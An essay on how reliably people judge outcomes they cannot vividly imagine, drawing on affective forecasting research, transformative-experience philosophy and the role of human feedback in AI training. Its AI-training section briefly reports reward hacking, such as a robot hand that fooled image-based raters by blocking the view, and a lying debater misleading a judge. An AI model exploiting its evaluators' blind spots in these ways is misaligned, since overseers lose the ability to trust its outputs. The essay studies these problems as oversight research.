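# Eliciting reliable human judgments about outcomes evaluators cannot vividly imagine

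## The problem of judging an outcome from a written description

People often have to judge an outcome they know only from a written description. A patient reads a leaflet about life on dialysis before deciding on treatment. Someone helping to train an AI system may read a plan nobody has carried out and say whether it looks good. When the outcome resembles something they have experienced, readers can use memory to fill gaps in the description. An unfamiliar outcome is one the reader has not experienced and cannot picture in enough detail to react to as if it were real. Health economists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued over how far to trust judgments of such outcomes, and AI researchers have joined them because they now train systems on human judgments.

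### Three tasks in one question

Suppose an evaluator reads two paragraphs about a future society whose members feel far less jealousy, grief and disappointment than people do today. A widow there mourns for a fortnight and then sleeps normally. A man who loses his partner to a friend sulks for an evening. People there otherwise live much as we do, working, bringing up children and quarrelling about politics. The evaluator must decide whether their society is better than ours.

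To judge an outcome from a written description, the evaluator first has to understand the text, which includes accepting what it stipulates and adding nothing to it. The evaluator then has to predict what would follow from those facts and how life there would feel from day to day. For example, they might have to predict whether marriages would last longer or shorter, or whether anybody would practice the violin for ten years if failing an audition hardly hurt. Evaluating how good or bad such a life would be is a separate step, which depends on everything the evaluator has understood and predicted.

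Three evaluators might all answer "worse" for different reasons. One assumes that the government drugs the population, which isn't in the description. Another expects people to lose their ambition. A third accepts the description and expects people to be contented and industrious, but still thinks two weeks is too short a time to mourn a husband. The recorded answers are identical, but only the third reflects a disagreement about value.

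Evidence suggests that each task can fail more or less on its own. For understanding, the best-known case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment in which readers must say whether they would plug into a machine that can supply any experiences they want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Weijers found in 2014 that 84% of participants would refuse, and that 34% of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy does not seem to help. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality had either rejected a stipulation or imagined something that was not in the text, compared with 39% of laypeople. These counts depend on who classifies the answers. Weijers treated "the machine seems scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination,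 although artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, a study by Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), healthy people who read a description of life on dialysis predicted a much worse mood than dialysis patients reported. For a week, 49 patients and 49 matched healthy people rated their mood on a scale from −2 to 2 whenever a handheld device beeped, which it did at random times. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone then read a scenario about a dialysis patient and estimated their own mood in that life. The healthy group's average estimate was −0.38, a negative mood. The wording of the scenario does not seem to have caused the error, because patients who read it estimated 0.63, close to the 0.61 they gave for their own typical week. Riis and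 colleagues could not rule out that patients use words like "very pleasant" for milder feelings than healthy people do, but they doubted it. The error fits impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

Evaluation is harder to isolate. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) comes close with a task that leaves participants almost nothing to predict. Participants saw two fictional patients on a screen and chose which of them should receive the only available kidney. The screen showed the relevant consequences, such as the years of life each patient would gain. Some pairs were repeated in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs where nearly everybody agreed, participants in the larger of the two experiments made their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, the figure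 was 86 to 88%. The consistency on easy pairs shows that participants were reading the screen, and unstable answers tended to be slow, so haste is a poor explanation. Participants were changing how they weighed the same facts. Someone who chooses differently on two days with the same facts in view has either made a mistake on one of them or has no settled view to report.

### Where unfamiliarity comes from

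The most obvious cause of this problem is that evaluators may never have experienced the outcome, like the healthy readers above, who have never had dialysis. A longer leaflet helps only partly, because no description of an illness is complete.

Evaluators also have trouble imagining scale. If the low-jealousy society has ten billion members, an evaluator will probably picture one household, and would picture the same household if the society had ten million. A report from someone who has been there can convey an experience the evaluator hasn't had, but no report can enable the evaluator to picture ten billion people.

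The outcome may also change the person who lives it. Health economists need numbers for how bad various conditions are, and they have disagreed for decades about whom to ask. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles on whether to ask people who have lived in a health state or members of the public who have read a description of it. Both sides cite adaptation. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair aerobics, grow skilled at it and come to want different things from life, and healthy readers fail to foresee this. But patients may also lower their expectations, deny how ill they are or forget what full health was like. Critics of relying on patients point to the "happy slave", whose contentment does not show that slavery is good. More data on how the changed person feels will not settle this, because the dispute is about whether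 that person's standards are the right ones to use. The low-jealousy society raises the same difficulty, since its widows would presumably consider a fortnight of mourning enough.

Finally, the evaluator may lack a concept. A reader in the year 1300 who was told that people of the future lie awake over their credit ratings could learn that a credit rating is a number without understanding why anyone would worry about it. If the low-jealousy society had some bond that took the place of sexual exclusiveness, whoever wrote the two paragraphs would have to call it "friendship" or "marriage", and either word would mislead. The reader would not notice, so this problem is harder to detect than the others.

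### What "reliable" can mean without an answer key

Researchers could score the dialysis predictions by comparing them with the moods that patients reported. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a standard ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone could know at least in principle. Nobody has a ground truth for whether the low-jealousy society is better than ours, so judgments about it can only be tested indirectly.

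The easiest way to test whether a judgment is reliable is to ask for it again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that on average they changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the scenario involved more trade-offs. Ratings of AI output can be even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then did so again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons; choosing at random would produce about 50%. Some of this instability comes from people who have no opinion and answer anyway, a pattern that the political scientist Philip Converse documented in surveys in 1964. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF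 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Passing the retest proves less than failing it, because an evaluator can repeat the same mistake. The evaluator who believes that the government drugs the low-jealousy society will say "worse" both weeks about a society that the text does not describe. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look highly reliable while measuring something other than what the researchers wanted. Whole groups can also answer consistently and still disagree with each other. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, respondents rated the same descriptions of births and their aftermath twice, 3 to 16 days apart. Agreement between the two rounds on a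 simple rating scale was substantial and differed little between the groups, yet which group a respondent belonged to explained 15% of the variation in ratings. Repeating the questions could not show which group, if any, had the values right. Averaging more answers does not remove systematic errors, which lean the same way across people or occasions.

A second test is to change the wording of a description while keeping the facts the same. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which people had scored requests to an AI system for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and identified pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels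 while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer might see some difference between the two requests, but hardly enough to justify a 100-point gap. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores overall, by about 13 points, which suggests that their errors tend to understate harm. This may partly be because raters who score nearly everything at 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

Agreement with people who have lived the outcome seems to be the closest available check on whether a judgment is correct. Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that experienced patients' valuations are more accurate because these patients are better informed. They reject the common reply that taxpayers should decide, because it addresses who should have a say over health budgets rather than whose valuation is correct. Public agencies disagree about whose valuations to use. The body that assesses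 treatments for England and Wales recommends the public's, while its Swedish counterpart prefers those of people in the condition. People who know their own condition well can still misjudge how it compares with the alternative. The dialysis patients in the study by Riis and colleagues thought their mood would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney trouble, but healthy people reported an average of only 0.83. A native of the low-jealousy society, if one existed, would likewise know that society but could misjudge life in ours.

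The most demanding test is whether a judgment survives reflection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019) describe the ideal as the answer a person would give after having their biases pointed out and being given all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can run that procedure, and Irving and Askell concede that it may not even be well defined for real people. It also conflicts with the retest, because someone who changes their mind for a good reason fails the retest even though their judgment has improved. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' choices came to depend on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. They ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier or the later answer in such cases, and do not claim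 that choice data alone can settle it.

### Why AI training makes the question practical

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments like these to train a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the process into three steps. People rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The paper represents a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the output being judged and ε is random noise. With enough ratings the noise cancels out, but a misreading or bias that most raters share is part of f, so it remains, and the reward model learns it as though it were a preference.

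Training then rewards the model for exploiting whatever the raters get wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand whose trainers used flat images to judge its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping because the images did not fully show the outcome. Developers now also use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that human preferences remain central to safety training, where no such check exists.

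An overseer is an evaluator whose judgment trains or steers an AI system, and the overseer's task gets harder as systems become more capable. If an AI system wrote the two paragraphs about the low-jealousy society and proposed to bring that society about, it might know far more than the overseer about what would happen, and its training might have taught it which paragraphs people like. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, researchers had made progress in limited settings, but there was no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight despite systematic human error as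 an open research problem.

Irving and Askell anticipated this problem in 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. They envisioned asking people many questions about what they want, training a model on the answers and optimizing an AI system accordingly. If people answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainties would be about machine learning. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, cannot think through very large problems, and sometimes face questions whose right answer depends on a particular community's customs. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of their paper, they also noted that including the word "morally" in a question can change people's judgments of how wrong an action is. They concluded that whether an alignment method works depends partly on how people judge, which only experiments with human judges can establish.

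Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They proposed having people play the debaters because AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language. Their own trials were informal, and the results were only partly encouraging. In one trial, about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question before weighing any arguments, and so believed the lying debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

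Language models have since removed the need for human stand-ins, but the harder problem in the 2019 paper remains. An experimenter can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers, but the method is meant for questions without them. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, then working up to questions of value. That helps only if people who judge well on checkable questions also judge well on the others, which Irving and Askell listed as an open question. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal led from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues were still asking what human feedback measures and how to correct for its biases.

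## Whether an outcome can be valued without having been experienced

Some of what an evaluator lacks may be impossible to write down. Philosophers distinguish knowledge by description, which a reader can get from a text, from knowledge by acquaintance, which comes only from having the experience. Their standard example is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about color from books and lectures. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Thomas Nagel made a related point in 1974. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and catching insects by mouth at dusk, but this only gives them an idea of how it would feel for a human to behave like a bat.

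### Paul's argument about transformative experience

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul turned Mary's predicament into an argument about choice. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies it to a couple deciding whether to have a first child. The couple do what parenting guides recommend: they picture life with a child, picture life without one, and choose whichever seems better. Paul argues that this method fails:

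1. People who have never had a child cannot know what having one will be like, just as Mary cannot know what seeing red is like.
2. The couple are choosing by what parenthood will be like, so its value to them depends on that.
3. To choose rationally, they need at least an approximate value for each outcome.
4. They therefore cannot choose rationally by this method, whether they decide for a child or against.

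The couple might guess the value correctly, but Paul replies that they would have no grounds for the guess. She also rejects decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance. One such rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst result is least bad. People can use it without knowing the probabilities of the results, but they still have to know the values. A traveler who has never tasted Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible results without knowing how intense either would be.

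Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. Tasting Vegemite is normally only epistemically transformative, but becoming a parent is both for most people. Someone who now prizes evenings with friends may prefer to stay at home once they have a child. Even if they could forecast parenthood perfectly, they would still not know whether to base the decision on their current preferences or the ones they would have as a parent.

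Paul's conclusion is more limited than it sounds. According to Bykvist and Stefánsson's *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), she holds that such choices cannot be rational under what she sees as our culture's paradigm of rational decision-making. Her argument doesn't apply to a couple who choose to have a child because they want an heir or help on the farm, rather than because of what parenthood will feel like. She does warn that parenthood could feel so good or so bad that the feeling outweighs everything else they considered.

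### How far imagination reaches

Parenthood may be a poor example of an experience that outsiders cannot know. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) reports that she knew a good deal about it beforehand because she had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend bring up a baby. She writes that loving her own child "feels much as I imagined it would." She also distinguishes not knowing which kind of parenthood one will get from not knowing what any kind would be like. For example, a woman cannot be sure whether she will have postpartum depression, but if she has been depressed before, she knows a lot about how it would feel.

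According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replied that Harman's earlier experiences may have been similar enough that becoming a parent did not transform her. That reply preserves the premise, but it would mean that one evaluator can know an outcome that another cannot, so nobody could tell from the description alone whether a given evaluator can know it.

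Kind (2020) argues in *What Imagination Teaches* that people can imagine considerably more unfamiliar experiences than Paul believes. Her main idea is imaginative scaffolding, in which people build up an unfamiliar experience by adding to, subtracting from and modifying familiar ones. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out roughly what a new trail to an oasis would be like. Paul's claim covers only fundamentally new kinds of experience, and Kind doubts that anyone can say what those are. She considers Everest, which climbers describe as life-changing and impossible to understand in advance. A climber who has been up Kilimanjaro and has used ice axes and oxygen masks has already had dangerous and exhausting climbs, so Everest is a new kind of experience only if "climbing Everest" counts as its own kind. By that standard, eating any new strawberry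 would be a new kind of experience too.

Scaffolding should work best when an experience has familiar parts. The encyclopedia notes that it looks weakest for someone who gains or loses a sense. Evaluators may also be unable to tell when they have scaffolded badly. The same entry describes Nomy Arpaly's view that our imaginations are poor because telling details do not occur to us. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Arpaly also thinks people overrate their powers of imagination, as when a depressed person's family refuses to believe that person's own account. The relatives would judge better if they relied more on that account than on their imagination.

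### Asking people who have been there

Harman's other objection is that an outsider may have no idea what an experience is like and still not be ignorant of its value. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and they all seem to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards. Someone who has not opened it can reasonably believe it is worth opening. Psychologists call the corresponding method of prediction surrogation and have tested it on everyday experiences.

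Harman also explains how such reports can mislead. A fourteen-year-old might reason that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it, so she should have one. Her forecast may be right, but her conclusion does not follow. Loving a child makes it reasonable for a mother to be glad that the child exists, even if having the child made her own life worse. Similarly, adults who grew up deaf may reasonably be glad of their lives, but this does not show that a safe cure in infancy would have been worse for them.

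She proposes asking people for their reasons. A mother who says only that without the pregnancy she would not have had her son is expressing attachment. If she can say what she gained, what she gave up and what her life would have been like otherwise, she is making the comparison the listener needs. This advice is useful to anyone who collects valuations from patients, but it does not address people whose standards have changed along with their circumstances. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, gives the extreme case of lobotomy, arguing that even if everyone who had the operation seemed content afterwards, that would be no reason to have it.

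### Putting numbers on one's own ignorance

Decision theorists already have a way to handle uncertainty about the world, and Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, proposes handling uncertainty about one's own values in the same way. The chooser lists the utilities that an experience might turn out to have, estimates a probability for each, multiplies and adds:

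expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Pettigrew imagines someone deciding whether to adopt, whose application is certain to succeed. This person learns from parents that parents fall into three groups.

| Parents' experience | Utility | Share of parents | Utility × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would rather not have had it | −12 | 0.3 | −3.6 |
| Good, but no better than other good things in life | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
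| The best thing in their lives | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The products add up to −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, adopting has the lower expected value, even though 70% of the parents value the experience positively. The chooser can calculate this without knowing what being a parent is like, using only the values and some evidence about how likely each one is.

Paul accepts that people can do this calculation but thinks that choosing this way is inauthentic. In her 2015 paper she imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because surveys suggest that childless people do better. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should play no part in the decision. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew answers that a chooser like Sally is using other people's reports as evidence about herself, not obeying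 the majority. If she learned that the people surveyed had drastically different values from hers in every other part of life, she would reasonably stop relying on the surveys.

The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a more practical worry, which Pettigrew sets out in his 2017 paper. The figures describe parents in general, but the chooser may also be male, gay, an adoptive parent or short of family support, and the figures for people like him may be quite different. Even a small difference could reverse the recommendation. If one parent in ten moved from the unhappy group to the middle one, the total would rise from −0.8 to 0.7. Moss concludes that probabilities obtained this way are not knowledge, and so cannot justify a major decision. Pettigrew replies that a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients would face the same objection, so it is not specific to transformative experience.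 He is right about that, but the objection still applies to anyone who uses a survey to predict how one particular person would fare.

Pettigrew's treatment of changing values is less complete. He suggests giving a weight to the values a person holds at each stage of life and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose someone rates adopting at −4 today but would rate it at 6 as a parent. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is 1. With 0.7 on today's values and 0.3 on the parent's, it is −1. The method does not determine the weights, and Pettigrew sees a case for either approach. Favoring present values means that a left-wing voter need not defer to the right-wing person they may become. It also allows someone to dismiss the values they would hold as a parent merely because those values differ from their current ones. *Transformative Experience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia reports Paul's complaint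 that the method treats a person's future selves as though they were other people. Another critic argues in *The value of risk in transformative experience* that the risk of regret, or of becoming someone you now find morally objectionable, is part of what makes choosing to transform good or bad, and that a standard way of measuring utilities leaves this risk out.

### Choosing in order to find out

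Paul thinks people can still make these choices rationally. In her view, someone can choose to become a parent to discover what it is like and who they will become, or refuse because they prefer to stay as they are. Either way, they are valuing discovery, not the experience itself. Bykvist (2015), reviewing *Transformative Experience*, describes this as a value that holds "no matter whether these experiences themselves are good or bad."

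Paul also grants that expert advice can help people pick the option most likely to make them happy, and says they should listen to it. But it does not help them understand the life they are picking. A surgeon could truthfully tell a blind man that green will be his favorite color once he can see, and the man would still not know what seeing green is like. Gaining sight would probably make him worse at getting around, at least by the methods he has spent his life perfecting, and would change how his wife and children treat him. Paul thinks that knowing what he stood to gain would help him understand why those drawbacks were worth accepting.

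In the same symposium, Bykvist argued that Paul's proposal suits new tastes in safe settings better than large life choices. Curiosity is reason enough to try durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive, because the worst likely result is an unpleasant mouthful. It is a much weaker reason to go to war, another of Paul's examples. A volunteer who would enlist however bad the war turned out to be has not really solved the problem of valuing it.

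### The fully informed evaluator

If missing knowledge spoils these judgments, a natural remedy is to imagine a fully informed evaluator. Several philosophers have gone further and defined a person's good as whatever such an evaluator would want. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information. Peter Railton, in two papers published in 1986, identifies a person's good with what a fully and vividly informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler with an upset stomach who craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

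On Brandt's and Railton's definitions, an evaluator must grasp the relevant facts vividly. Someone who can recite the facts about dialysis but has no sense of what a session is like does not yet qualify. A more vivid grasp of an outcome brings the evaluator closer to the standard only if they grasp all the relevant facts equally well. Someone who is vividly aware of one option but has only a vague idea of the other would not qualify either. J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same fact can be represented vividly in more than one way, and that a person's desires may depend on which representation they use.

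Lonnie needs to know only one medical fact. Comparing whole lives is much harder, and David Sobel argued in 1994 that no evaluator could do it. An evaluator who learns about the lives from reports has Mary's problem of not knowing what the experiences are like. If the evaluator instead lives each life in turn, the earlier ones change how the later ones are experienced. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish life, which may be what it is partly because the person living it has never known the alternatives. An evaluator who remembers a career in New York can't find out what that is like. Sobel also considered having the evaluator forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he saw little reason to trust the preferences of someone who had just been through that.

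Connie Rosati argued in 1995 against the idea that an evaluator could judge every possible life from a single point of view. How a life feels depends partly on the character and concerns of the person living it. A quiet week is a different experience for a timid person than for a bold one, and an evaluator who remembers both must remember them with some character of their own. Rosati also asked why such an evaluator's preferences should settle what is good for anyone else, since a being who could hold every possible life in mind would be very unlike the person it was supposed to advise.

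These objections count more against the full definition than against the modest claim that an evaluator who has experienced two lives judges between them better than one who has experienced only one. Even so, experiencing both doesn't guarantee a better judgment. Most of the dialysis patients described earlier had presumably once been healthy, yet the patients still overestimated how good their mood would have been without kidney disease.

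### Judging outcomes for other people

Paul is writing about people who choose for themselves, and some of her argument does not apply when the outcome will happen to somebody else. A health official who relies on patients' reports to value a treatment is not being inauthentic, because the official's own feelings about the illness were never supposed to decide the matter. The official also should not choose for the sake of discovery, since it would be wrong to put patients through something merely to find out what it is like. Moss's worry about groups and the problem of changed values still apply. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) considers people who justify such decisions by predicting that the other person will later be glad, and finds that reasoning tempting but limited.

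Evaluators do not need to have experienced an outcome to judge the parts of it whose value does not depend on how it feels. They can judge whether people consented to a change, how many died in bringing it about and who was made worse off from a description they accept. People who turn down Nozick's experience machine because they want to do things, and not merely seem to do them, evidently think some of these parts matter. Experience also matters less when something the evaluator does understand is bad enough to settle the question. Harman's example is a child who would live briefly, suffer throughout and never know any joy. *Transformative Experience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, from Rachel McKinnon. For a trans person at risk of suicide, the alternative to transitioning may be so terrible that transitioning is rational even without knowing what life afterwards will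 be like.

It is much harder to judge how good a new kind of experience is, or how much of a familiar good is worth giving up for it, without having had the experience. People who have had it can help if they resemble the people who will be affected, but no one has lived in the low-jealousy society yet. Scaffolding can help an evaluator imagine an evening's sulk over a lost partner, since most people have sulked over something. Imagining forty years of marriage between two people who have never feared losing each other is much harder. The closest people to ask are those who feel little jealousy today, but they live among jealous neighbors and often with jealous partners, so their reports may not apply to a society where jealousy is rare.

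Living in a society that mourns a husband for two weeks would not settle whether two weeks is long enough, because an evaluator who stayed until its grief felt familiar might also have adopted its standards.

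## Predicting how an outcome will feel

Psychologists can score at least one part of such a judgment, the prediction of how an event will feel. They ask people for this prediction, called an affective forecast, before the event and use what people report feeling afterward as the ground truth. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* treats these forecasts as a way to measure the kind of imagining that Paul's argument is about.

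Even an evaluator with sound values will probably undervalue a life if they expect it to be miserable when the people living it are content. An accurate forecast of how the life feels is still not enough to determine how good it is.

### From simulation to forecast

Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early research, describe forecasting in three steps. A person simulates the event using memories, the simulation produces an immediate feeling, and the person uses that feeling to predict how the event will feel. For example, someone with a colonoscopy next week pictures the procedure, becomes anxious, and concludes that they will be anxious on the day.

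Other things affect the person's mood at both times, so there are two relations to compare:

feeling now = f(simulated event, present circumstances)

feeling later = f(actual event, later circumstances)

How a person feels when imagining an event reliably predicts how they will feel during it only if imagining it affects them as the event will, and their present circumstances affect them as the later ones will. If neither condition holds, the two errors could cancel out, but nobody can count on that.

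Gilbert and Wilson describe several ways simulations differ from events. People build simulations from unrepresentative memories. Those who have missed several trains tend to recall the worst occasion when they imagine missing another. People also leave out details that seem incidental. In one study, students heard about an interesting lecture in an inconvenient place and a boring one nearby. They expected to attend the interesting one if the lectures were a year away, but chose the boring one nearby if the lectures were tomorrow. Simulations are also short and mostly cover the beginning of an event. People who imagine becoming paraplegic are more likely to picture the first day than the 297th.

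Even a good simulation can mislead if circumstances change. Hungry people expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next morning, apparently because they would enjoy it now.

All these problems should be worse for an unfamiliar outcome, because the evaluator has no memory of it and must rely on whichever memory seems closest. An evaluator who imagines losing a partner in the low-jealousy society will probably draw on their own worst night of jealousy. They will then feel jealous and may count that feeling against the society, although the people who live there would hardly feel it. The evaluator's temperament is one of the present circumstances, and it is difficult to set aside.

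### Why people expect events to affect them so much

The best-known result of this research is impact bias. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be after winning or losing tenure, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the first five years, they predicted an average of 5.90 if they won it and 3.42 if they did not. Among people whose tenure decisions had come in the previous five years, those who had won it reported an average of 5.24 and those who had lost it 4.71. The second group had only seven people, too few to show that losing tenure makes no difference, but they were significantly happier than the forecasters expected to be. Forecasts for the sixth to tenth years were about right, so the professors foresaw that they would recover but overestimated how long it would take.

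Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that people who are denied tenure may never have cared much about it. They therefore followed a group of voters through an event the voters could not control, the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted a happiness of 4.07 on the same scale but reported 5.33, slightly above their rating before the vote. They had also come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, before he took office. They had not predicted this change, which suggests that people can fail to predict their evaluations as well as their moods.

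Forecasts of good events were more accurate than forecasts of bad ones in this research. Students without a partner predicted that their happiness would be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported between 5.7 and 5.9. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted 3.89 for two months afterwards, while those who had been through one reported about 5.4. Later studies found that people also overestimated how happy good events would make them.

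One cause of impact bias is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much one will think about an event and underestimating how much other events will affect one's thoughts and feelings. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Focalism* with college football fans. About two months before a game, 27 fans predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. Some first filled in a "diary" for a day just after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend in class, eating, studying and so on. Their team won. Fans who had not done the diary had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale, but were 0.14 below it. Those who had done it had expected to be 0.08 above and were 0.54 below.

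Forecasters seem to be wrong mainly about what they will be thinking about. When Wilson and colleagues asked other fans on a Monday or Tuesday what they had been thinking about that day, only 3 of the 283 thoughts they listed were about Saturday's game.

Written descriptions probably encourage focalism, because a writer explaining an unfamiliar outcome tends to concentrate on what is different about it. The two paragraphs about the low-jealousy society, for example, include only one sentence about everything that stays the same. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by a nonprofit that studies well-being, describes a 1998 study by Schkade and Kahneman in which people in California and the American Midwest reported almost identical satisfaction with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied on a scale from −5 to 5.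 People think of the weather when they compare the two places, but it matters little to their overall satisfaction.

The other main cause is immune neglect. People usually find ways to explain away a setback, and Gilbert and colleagues call this ability a psychological immune system. Immune neglect is the failure to allow for it when predicting how a setback will feel. To test for it, they had women students apply for a paid job by answering questions into a microphone. Half believed that a single business student would decide from questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that three business students would hear answers to relevant questions and reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Everyone was then rejected. Rejection by the single judge is easier to dismiss as unfair, so it should hurt less after a while.

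On a ten-point scale, the applicants predicted that ten minutes after a rejection they would be about 2 points less happy than when they arrived, whether the process was fair or not. Those rejected fairly were only 1.26 points less happy, and those rejected unfairly were as happy as when they arrived. The overestimate was large and statistically clear. The evidence that its size depended on fairness is weaker, because the researchers' planned comparison was significant but the broader test of the pattern was not.

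Another of their experiments is closer to judging from a written summary. Women read a short summary of a news story about an infant's death and predicted how fearful and worried the full story would make them. They expected a rise of more than 2 points on a nine-point scale. Other women read the full story and reported a rise of 1.34 when nobody was to blame for the death and 0.12 when the babysitter and parents had been careless. Only 29 women read the full story, but the summary plainly gave the others a poor idea of how it would affect them.

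### The dispute over the size of the error

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that much of the apparent bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people read about losing an election and predict how happy they will be in general a month later. With the loss fresh in mind, most people think they are being asked how they will feel about it. A month later, the researcher asks how happy they are in general without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues had people predict and later report both kinds of feeling, for an election and for an exam grade. People accurately predicted their feelings about the event. They overestimated its effect on their feelings in general when the later question did not mention it, and clarifying the forecasting question reduced this error.

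Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that Levine's review of earlier research had left out much contrary evidence. They and their colleagues had already answered a version of the objection in *Immune Neglect*, where rejected applicants rated their mood ten minutes after the bad news, when they could hardly have forgotten it. Gilbert and colleagues also argued that forecasters who fail to realize they will soon be thinking about other things are making a real mistake about the future, not an artifact of the question.

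That last point seems right for anyone judging a whole life. An evaluator needs to know what an ordinary day on dialysis is like, including the hours when the patient is thinking about something else. An evaluator who instead predicts how dialysis feels to someone dwelling on it will rate the life too low, whether from bias or misunderstanding. Levine's result does suggest that stating exactly which feeling the question is about would be an easy improvement.

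The size of the error also depends on how researchers define accuracy. Suppose a woman rates how pleasant she expects three events to be, from 0 to 100, and later rates how pleasant they were:

| Event | Forecast | Experience | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| Quiet weekend | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| Root canal | 15 | 40 | −25 |

Her forecasts miss by almost 17 points on average, so her absolute accuracy is poor, but her relative accuracy is excellent because she enjoyed events more when she had expected to enjoy them more. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found this pattern across earlier studies.

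Relative accuracy is enough for choosing the better of two outcomes, but not for deciding how much to give up for one of them, such as how many years on dialysis would be worth one year in full health. People can get even the order wrong when they attend to the wrong features. Happier Lives Institute describes students who were about to be randomly assigned to a dormitory. They expected the building, which varied a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life there, which varied less. The same students said that social life mattered more when they were asked directly.

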